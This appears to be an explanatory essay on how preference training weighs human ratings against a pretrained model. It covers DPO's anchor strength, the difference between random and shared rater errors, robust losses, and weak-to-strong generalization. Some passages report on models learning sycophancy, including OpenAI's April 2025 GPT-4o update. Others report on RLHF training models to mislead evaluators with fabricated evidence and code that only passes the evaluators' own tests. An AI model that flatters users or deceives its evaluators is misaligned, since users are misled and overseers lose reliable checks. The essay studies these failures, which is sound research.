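w_new = 0.8 × 0.3^5 / ( 0.8 × 0.3^5 + 0.2 × 0.5^5 ) ≈ 0.24

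A single such label would have lowered the weight only to 0.71, and ten to 0.02. Five labels that the predictor had given a probability of 0.7 would have raised it to 0.96.

The weight w then mixes two solutions for any conflict pair on that topic. In the earlier example (a margin of −3, 70% of raters in favour and β at 0.5), the exact solution gives the raters' choice a probability of 21% with the reference model and 84% without it. The mixture gives it 34% at the starting weight and 70% after the five labels. Multiplying the reference margin by w in a single DPO run would have a similar effect, giving 33% and 73%. HyPO instead sets the margin to zero as soon as one label conflicts.

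The flat alternative should apply only to the choice between the two rated answers, because a flat distribution over all text would mostly produce gibberish.

As in the medical version, the result depends on what "flat" means. It could mean that every label is a coin flip, or that labels on a topic favour the reference model's choice at some unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The second assumption gives five conflicting labels in a row a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/32, which lowers the weight from 0.24 to 0.06. The result also depends on how labels are grouped into topics. Broad topics would let the model's errors about Pacific capitals reduce its weight on European ones, while narrow topics would leave too few labels to learn from.

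### When the labels are at fault

The success of these methods is weak evidence that they trust the right source. β-DPO and ε-DPO move β in opposite directions on many of the same pairs, yet both beat plain DPO on a benchmark with an AI judge. Neither paper tests conflict pairs separately against known answers. An adaptive β, like a fixed one, limits how far a model moves but not in which direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, in a sweep of β on Pythia-1B, a stronger penalty kept the model closer to its starting point but reduced exploration. The paper's own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak on a separate measure of quality.

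Moving references add a risk of drift, because each new reference inherits any errors from the last round of training. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that in image generation, a reference that follows the trained model too closely lets it drift and exploit flaws in the reward. They added a second penalty, whose strength depends on the reward, to tie the model to the fixed pretrained one. They designed it to allow fast learning early in training and limit exploitation later, roughly the reverse of the schedule in *ANCHOR*.

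The robust mixture measures conflict with the original reference model, but like the medical version it always treats that conflict as evidence against the prior. Suppose the reference model gives Port Vila 60% and Luganville 40%, and raters who have never looked up Vanuatu's capital all choose Luganville. Five such raters reduce the reference model's weight from 0.8 to 0.57, and twenty reduce it to 0.04. The calculation would be the same if Luganville were the capital, because neither part of the mixture allows for raters who share a mistake.

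## Whether errors in human feedback are random or shared

The robust mixture fails on the Vanuatu question because every rater makes the same mistake. Independent mistakes would do much less harm. Suppose that 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but that raters click the wrong button 20% of the time, at random. The recorded share for A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. As ratings accumulate, A becomes more likely to win the majority, but the recorded share approaches 74% rather than 90%.

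On a conflict pair with a reference margin of −3, the raters' choice wins if β is below 0.73 at 90%, but the fall to 74% lowers that threshold to 0.35 (applying Theorem 3.1 to these invented numbers). Random errors therefore make a given anchor stronger than the developer intended. The developer can fix this by collecting more ratings and either correcting for the errors or lowering β.

If most raters share a mistake, collecting more ratings doesn't help, and lowering β favours the wrong answer. So when raters disagree with the reference model, β may need to be lower or higher, depending on whether the raters' errors are random or shared.

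### What agreement and noise figures measure

The simplest evidence is how often two people label the same pair of responses alike. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 samples. Agreement is lower on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogue dataset that β-DPO used. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. The 50 people Wu recruited online matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

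If every pair has a right answer and two raters err independently at the same rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Solving for e, which these sources do not do, gives error rates of 11% for *TaP*, 16% for InstructGPT, and 25% and 33% for the two HH-RLHF figures. It is doubtful, however, that every pair has a right answer or that raters err independently. The estimates are too high when raters disagree because they want different things, and too low when raters agree because they share a mistake. In *TaP*'s test, AI judges agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which could mean that they were more accurate or had the same biases.

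*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated noise in five datasets with Cleanlab, a software tool that flags a label when a classifier not trained on that example confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
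| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

A flagged label is hard to predict from the text, but it may still be correct. HelpSteer's labels are scores for single answers, while SHP's come from votes on Reddit comments, which also depend on timing and humour. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 items in HH-RLHF, twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, so the classifier probably judged each answer separately. If so, it could flag a correct comparison when the preferred answer is bad but still better than the other.

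The 39% figure for HH-RLHF is also probably not a rate of random error. If 39% of the labels were random mistakes, even a perfect model could match only 61% of them. But when Wu trained a small reward model on HH-RLHF, its accuracy stayed above 61% even after Wu reversed 30% of the training labels. Many of the flagged labels must therefore be correct, or wrong in ways a model can learn to predict. Cleanlab's estimate can also be too low, because a mistake that raters make consistently is easy to predict and so is not flagged.

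Measuring error properly requires a known right answer. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with such an answer, a reward computed by a program, on two simulated tasks in which a robot hand turns a pen. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time on one task and 55% on the other. Random slips cannot push the rate above 50%, except by chance in a small sample, so the raters were probably judging by something other than the programmed reward, which may or may not have been a mistake.

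### Slips, differences in values and shared bias

A rater who knows that Port Vila is the capital of Vanuatu but clicks the wrong answer has made a slip. Two raters who disagree about whether a reply should be brief or thorough may value different things. Raters who all choose Luganville because the answer sounds confident share a bias. Collecting more ratings averages out slips, but it only measures a difference in values more precisely and does not remove it.

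Asking the same person twice helps to identify slips. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same annotator gave to very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs in one dataset and 36% in another. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and probably had no preference. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

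The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so treating their ratings as random noise would make the data look more permissive than the more consistent half's ratings. Repeating questions also misses some problems because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who takes it to mean "supportive" can each be perfectly consistent.

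Wu found that raters often fail to notice when a label no longer matches their choice. On four trials per person, participants chose the better of two AI answers and were then asked to justify their choice, but the page showed the answer they had rejected. They failed to report the swap in 91% of these trials. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". The experiment shows that a written justification is a poor check on a label, but not that the original choices were wrong.

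### Correcting for a known rate of random errors

If labels flip at random at a known rate ε, a developer can correct the training loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use

robust loss = ( (1 − ε) × L(A, B) − ε × L(B, A) ) / (1 − 2ε)

where L(A, B) is the ordinary DPO loss when the label favours A, and L(B, A) is the loss with the label reversed. Subtracting the second term removes what the flipped labels contribute on average.

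Suppose that A is truly better, that ε is 0.2, and that β times the model's movement towards A is 1. The ordinary loss is 0.313 with the correct label and 1.313 with the reversed one. The robust loss is

- (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020 with the correct label
- (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313) / 0.6 = 1.647 with the reversed label.

The correct label appears 80% of the time, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which equals the loss that clean labels would give. The correction also turns a recorded share of 74% back into (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 90%.

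With this correction, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper limit on the trained model's error that grows with 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. Compared with having no flipped labels, keeping that limit constant takes about 2.8 times as many ratings at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise. Robust DPO held up better than ordinary DPO when Chowdhury and colleagues flipped labels at random, which is the kind of error they designed it to handle.

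### Why the correction fails when errors depend on content

Suppose instead that raters err 10% of the time on five pairs out of six, but 70% of the time on the sixth, where the wrong answer sounds more confident. The average error rate is still 20%. On the confident pairs, the correction lowers the right answer's recorded share from 30% to (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about 17%, so support for the wrong answer rises from 70% to 83%. On the other pairs, the corrected share is 117%, which is not a valid probability and pushes the model towards unlimited certainty.

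Using the true error rate for each kind of pair would fix both problems, but that rate cannot be determined from the labels, because a 70–30 split among raters looks the same whether the majority is right or wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which doesn't help if the held-out labels contain the same mistakes.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, let the flip probability η differ from pair to pair. The error in the average training gradient is then the average of

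η × ( gradient with the label reversed − gradient with the correct label )

so it depends on which pairs have a high η as well as on how many. For ambiguous pairs they set η to 1 − σ(α × reward gap), where a smaller α means noisier raters. With α at 0.5, raters would get 27% of labels wrong when the true rewards differ by 2, and 48% when they differ by 0.2. This is more realistic than a single rate, but η never exceeds one half, so most raters are still right on every pair. Good results under this kind of noise say little about shared bias. The method that Pan and colleagues propose has a similar limit, since it drops labels that conflict with those on similar text and would keep a mistake that raters make consistently.

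The effect of labeling errors also depends on which labels are wrong, as well as how many. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which a reward model's preference was weakest, the retrained model changed its preference on 40% of pairs, nearly as many as after reversing half of all labels at random (44%). Reversing the 30% on which the preference was strongest changed the model's preference on only 23% of pairs.

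Random errors can turn into a systematic bias during training. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were reversed. The reward model could no longer learn about quality from the labels, so it relied more on length.

### Preferences for length, confidence and agreement

Human ratings often favour longer answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* cites an earlier model that learned from votes on the question site StackExchange and wrote long, lower-quality answers. A preference for length may not be an error, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needed. The evidence on confidence is stronger, because Hosking and colleagues checked the assertive answers for factual errors.

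Agreement with the user raises a similar difficulty. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users when they need correcting, but agreeing with a user who is right is accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and score how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

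| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore appropriate, which weakens the claim that raters simply reward flattery. But visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, strongly favoured answers that agreed with invalid moral claims. Annotators for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly favoured answers that corrected such claims. One group of raters can share a bias that another group lacks, so adding raters from other groups may help even when adding more from the same group would not.

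Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how such a bias reaches the finished model even with unlimited ratings. For a prompt containing a false belief, they pair each agreeing answer with each correcting one, take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and average over all pairs. If the average is positive and the reward model fits the ratings perfectly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward, and light training makes them more common. Strong preferences affect the average more than weak ones. If agreement wins 60% of votes on nine pairs out of ten but only 1% on the tenth, the average is slightly negative and correcting answers get the higher average reward.

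They also point out that a model already confident in the right answer changes little. This protection depends on the strength of the anchor, β. At β = 1, a one-point lead in reward raises the probability of a false answer from 1% to only 2.7%, but at β = 0.1 the same lead would make the model usually give the false answer.

Shapira and colleagues then took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, so a weaker anchor would help on some questions and hurt on others. They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief, but this requires a reliable way to detect false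 beliefs, and they have not tested the penalty in training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

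OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI decided to trust the users' ratings and launched the update. By Sunday, April 27, it had reversed that decision. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

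The user trial could not have caught the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward measured. OpenAI's account is less useful for judging how much of the problem came from the ratings, because the company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice users later regret, but less with false beliefs they never discover.

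### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

A developer can measure raters' errors directly when the right answers are known. Wen and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two seven-billion-parameter models. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each program.

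The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer as correct.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators worked at least as hard on the later answers. When answering questions, the trained model invented or selected evidence more convincingly. When writing programs, it produced code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, so the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

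With the first reward, evaluators' overall error rate on two-choice questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. Random mistakes could not push the rate above 50%, and a majority vote would probably have raised it further. But the results come from small models and hurried evaluators, and the reward for programs imitated human checking instead of using human ratings.

Later studies suggest that replacing people with AI judges does not reliably remove the problem. Wu had AI judges choose between two answers, then pressured them to switch. The median judge switched 91.4% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by a small amount, 2.95 percentage points, and the researchers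 had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

Sycophancy in a finished model is also weak evidence about its raters, because the prompt can increase it without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

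### Which ratings deserve most trust

Ratings are most reliable when they concern the rater's own preferences. If someone prefers a shorter reply or a warmer tone, that choice is evidence of the preference the developer wants to learn, and no outside fact can contradict it. Raters can also judge factual claims well if they have enough time and a source to check. Without these, they have to rely on cues such as the reply's confidence, length and apparent evidence, which mislead many people in the same direction.

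People's ratings of what they want still need to be checked. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items, rewording others, and giving less weight to answers that change for no good reason. Even stable preferences may not be shared by people who weren't asked, and a user who enjoys flattery today may regret it later.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that factual ratings are worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who holds a misconception will favour the answer that repeats it. They have not tested this. The Chatbot Arena results are consistent with it, since voters there write their own prompts, but Chatbot Arena differs from the other two datasets in many other ways.

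A preference label often reflects both what a rater wants and what they believe to be true. A rater who prefers "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" to "maybe Port Vila" may want a direct answer, believe that Luganville is the capital, or both. A developer could isolate the belief by showing the rater two equally confident answers that name different cities, and isolate the wish for directness with two correct answers that differ in confidence. The developer could then weaken the anchor for tone without weakening it for the name of the city.

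## Whether the pretrained model is right when it disagrees with raters

A strong anchor to the pretrained model's answer about a city's name helps only if that answer is more likely to be correct than the raters' answer. Researchers can test this by training a capable model on labels that contain mistakes, then checking its answers against the truth. On yes-or-no questions, a model that ends up more accurate than its labels must have been right in most of the cases where it disagreed with them.

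### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran this experiment at OpenAI with a small language model in place of human raters. They trained the small model (the teacher) on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger pretrained model (the student) on the teacher's labels. A second copy of the large model, trained on correct labels, set a ceiling. Their measure of success was

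share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy. A student that merely copies its teacher recovers none of the gap.

The students almost always beat their teachers. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median share recovered across 22 language tasks was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a confidence term, which rewards the student for keeping its own answers. In its simplest form, the student trains towards

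(1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the teacher gives a true statement a 30% chance of being true, the student leans towards "true", and α is 0.5. The target is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1, or 65%, so the student keeps its answer. When the teacher and student were close in size, the confidence term helped little or did harm.

Burns and colleagues think that the student already learned most of these tasks in pretraining, so the labels mainly specify which task to do. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them, which supports this view. The research group EleutherAI gives a Bayesian description of the effect, in which the labels fit the teacher's shortcuts better than they fit the truth, but the student's prior favours the truth.

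EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat the teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence term helped on 16 of them, which is weak evidence of a general benefit. EleutherAI also tried dropping the labels that conflicted most with simple classifiers built on the student's internal activations. The student did worse than when it trained on every label, so a conflict with the stronger model was a poor reason to discard a label.

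The results were weakest on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred, where the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Students also began to copy their teachers' errors as training went on. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point required the correct labels.

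Human errors may be easier for a student model to copy than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably represent human behavior clearly, whereas the student models in their experiments may not have represented a small model's behavior that clearly. A student that knows Port Vila is the capital of Vanuatu may also know that many people would guess Luganville. If raters keep choosing Luganville, the student fits their labels better by predicting what people would guess than by giving the true answer.

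### The misfit theorem

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%, and looks for the answer in what each knows that the other does not. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for models that predict a numerical score. Write d(f, g) for the average squared difference between the scores of f and g. Then

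d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher)

The last term is the misfit, the disagreement that remains between student and teacher after training. The student's error is therefore smaller than the teacher's by at least the misfit. The theorem has four conditions:

- training minimises squared error
- the functions that the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set
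- the true function is in that set
- training finds the function in the set that fits the teacher's scores best.

The set is convex if, for example, training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network.

The proof treats each function as a point in space. Training finds the point in the student's set nearest to the teacher, which is the teacher's projection onto the set. The lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step from the student towards the truth would also move closer to the teacher. Convexity keeps that step inside the set, so the student could not have been the nearest point. The squared distance from the teacher to the truth is therefore at least the squared distance from the student to the teacher plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

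An invented example shows what the theorem does and doesn't cover. Suppose a pretrained student treats two wordings of an answer as equivalent, so it always gives them equal scores. The correct score for both is 0.6, but the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.5. The student fits the teacher's scores best by giving both 0.7. The average squared error is 0.05 for the teacher and 0.01 for the student. The difference, 0.04, equals the misfit, which is the average squared gap between their scores.

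If the teacher instead overrates both wordings at 0.9, the student can match it perfectly, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. If the teacher's scores of 0.9 and 0.5 are correct, the student still scores both at 0.7 and the misfit is still 0.04, but the student has introduced all of that error. The theorem no longer applies, because the student cannot represent the correct scores. So a large disagreement with raters counts in a model's favour only if there is reason to think the model can represent the truth and cannot easily represent the raters' mistake.

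Charikar and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the theorem that allows for finite data and a truth slightly outside the set. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification, but the student must then minimise KL(student‖teacher), the reverse of the usual training objective.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the requirements that the set be convex and contain the truth. They average over many possible training runs of teacher and student, and for squared error they obtain

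student error ≤ teacher error − misfit + ε

ε = 2 × √(student error) × √(average squared distance from the student to the mean teacher)

The mean teacher is the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced this student. If the student's predictions exactly match this average, ε is zero and the gain equals the misfit, which is then the variance of individual teachers around their mean. The student has therefore removed the teachers' random scatter but kept any error they all share.

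In their experiments, students trained on the averaged labels of several teachers did better than students of a single teacher, mainly because averaging reduced variance. Larger students also had less bias, so a stronger pretrained model can correct systematic error as well as random error. When the loss is cross-entropy, the upper bound on the student's error also includes the entropy of its predictions, so confident predictions tighten the bound. This fits the success of the confidence term that Burns and colleagues used.

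*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) finds a similar divide in ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. A student can do better than its teacher if the teacher's penalty was so weak that it fitted noise. If the teacher's penalty was already at or above its best value, the student never does better. In a separate model of a small neural network, however, a pretrained student learned the easy part of a task from its teacher while keeping its knowledge of a harder part that the teacher could not learn. Correcting a mistake that raters share has to rely on this kind of prior knowledge.

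### Labels from the model itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the teacher altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has a pretrained model label a dataset by looking for labels that make sense together. It gives each complete set of labels a score:

score = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

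The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests the labels all follow one idea, such as "this solution is correct". The second part checks that the labels don't contradict each other. For example, two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, and two answers can't each be better than the other. Without this part, the search can give every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

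Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples at random, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, accept it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.
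5. Repeat, returning to earlier examples from time to time, then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape from a poor start. On average, it needed two to four steps per example.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on judging solutions to school maths problems, judging answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. They used the last task to measure an ability that models already have and people mostly lack. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on labels from each source.

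| Task | Correct labels | Crowdworkers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Five human annotators identified the author's gender correctly only 60% of the time. If their choices had been used as training labels, the pretrained model would have deserved more trust than the annotators.

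The Alpaca result is harder to interpret. Each training label came from one person, while the correct test answer was the majority view of four people. ICM therefore predicted typical opinion better than a model trained on one person's label per example. If most people share a mistake about which reply is helpful, that mistake will be scored as correct.

Wen and colleagues used a version of ICM to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained model. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, and they trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. Compared with an assistant trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, this one scored about the same on average, higher on chat and safety, and lower on maths and code. The scores came from a reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they reflect another reward model's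 preferences.

When the researchers tested the reward models directly, training on 5,000 human labels beat training on ICM's labels on average for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, the reward model trained on human labels reached 66%, while most others scored close to chance. Good human labels evidently contained information that the pretrained model could not supply.

### How much of the gain needs the search

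A pretrained model's first verdict can be a poor guide to how well it can judge. When Wen and colleagues asked the pretrained Llama models directly for a verdict, accuracy was about 48% on maths, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA. The KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's probability of writing an answer close to the pretrained model's. That probability differs from both the model's first verdict and its ability to judge, so ICM's success is not direct evidence for a larger β.

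Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt was enough to recover 53% to 93% of the gap between asking the model outright and prompting it with many correct labels. A simple method that reused the model's own predictions as examples, and removed contradictions between them, recovered 83% to 100%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the task clear to the model, and ICM's compute-intensive search added little.

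They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. The TruthfulQA result bears most closely on shared misconceptions, but the true labels leaked into it. To check for contradictions, ICM grouped answers by their true labels and forced all the wrong answers to a question to have the same label. If the model could easily tell that one of them was false, this grouping revealed that the others were false too.

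Wen and colleagues had trained on about 2,000 examples per task. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at that size. They suggest that larger training runs teach the model new things, which it cannot learn from its own labels.

### Where the model's own judgement fails

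Wen and colleagues built one test that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun and made pairs of poems in which only the right choice contained the word "sun". ICM did no better than guessing, because the model could not have learned this person's taste in pretraining.

Other failures are harder to notice. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests are too easy. They built datasets with three complications that real data often have. They used repeated prompting with the model's own predictions in place of ICM, because it takes much less compute and is about as accurate. They also tested probes, which are simple classifiers meant to predict whether a statement is true from a model's internal activations.

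One complication is that another feature can be more prominent in the model than truth. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On a set of public claims, including some by politicians, the researchers asked for factual correctness, but nearly every method sorted the claims by political leaning instead. Only combinations of many probes avoided this.

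The model's errors can resemble the raters'. A rater may favour an answer that agrees with them, and a model may favour an answer that somebody in the prompt agrees with. Replacing the rater's judgement with the model's would not help in such a case.

Unbalanced data caused problems in a security test of whether the methods could separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The researchers scored each method by the chance that it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so random guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, only a probe trained on a separate set of easy, labelled statements exceeded 0.75. It scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter model.

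Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Every unsupervised method was roughly as confident about the politics as about the maths, or more so. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, they add that repeated prompting ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct. So a strong, consistent verdict from a pretrained model does not prove that the question has an answer.

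### Confidence before and after tuning

If a model's confidence were reliable, developers could use it to decide which conflicts the model should win. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence. These are averages over their six models:

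| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 6.2 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 |

Tuning made the models slightly more accurate but much worse at showing when they might be wrong. They were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it came from the user, by an average of 16 points on one measure. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage didn't solve the problem. Even the base models' stated percentages were off by 17 to 52 points, so the useful signal is in the probabilities they assign to answers.

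For open questions, those probabilities have to be added up by meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. All the ways of saying "Port Vila" then count as one answer, so differences in wording don't distort the result. In more than 650 tests on trivia, hard factual questions and maths, base models, even small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. They became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about maths before answering.

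The same paper followed one Mistral model through training and found that it was better calibrated after supervised fine-tuning alone than after DPO, so a reference model taken before preference training may still give useful confidence estimates. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's chat version was also more sensitive to how a question was phrased than its base version was. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the miscalibration to benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

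A model that is well calibrated over all questions can still be wrong when it disagrees with raters. As in the earlier illustration, a model that is right 60% of the time is wrong in most of its disagreements with raters who are right 70% of the time. Calibration lets a developer compare the model with raters on each question. With two possible answers and one independent rater, the model's answer is more likely to be right whenever its confidence exceeds the rater's accuracy on that kind of question. If a well-calibrated model gives Port Vila a 95% chance and a rater who is right 70% of the time chooses Luganville, the chance of Port Vila falls only to 89% (these papers do not make this calculation). If a confident tone misleads raters so often that they are right only 40% of the time, a rater's choice of Luganville raises the chance of Port Vila, for example from 60% to 69%.

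Base models' good calibration probably doesn't extend to common misconceptions. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts good calibration only when the questions resemble the pretraining text as a whole, and a set of questions chosen because people get them wrong doesn't resemble it. On such questions, a base model may confidently repeat the popular error.

### Facts, social judgement and personal taste

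The pretrained model is most likely to be right when it disagrees with raters about well-documented facts that they do not look up. To check its answer for the capital of Vanuatu, a developer could sample the base model many times and group the answers by city. If 95% of them named Port Vila, a few hurried ratings for Luganville would be a poor reason to change the answer. At 60%, neither source is reliable enough, and the developer should look it up. Answers in maths and programming are often easy to check, and good labels there have taught models things they did not already know. When a program or an expert can check the answer, the developer should trust that check over both the pretrained model and ordinary raters.

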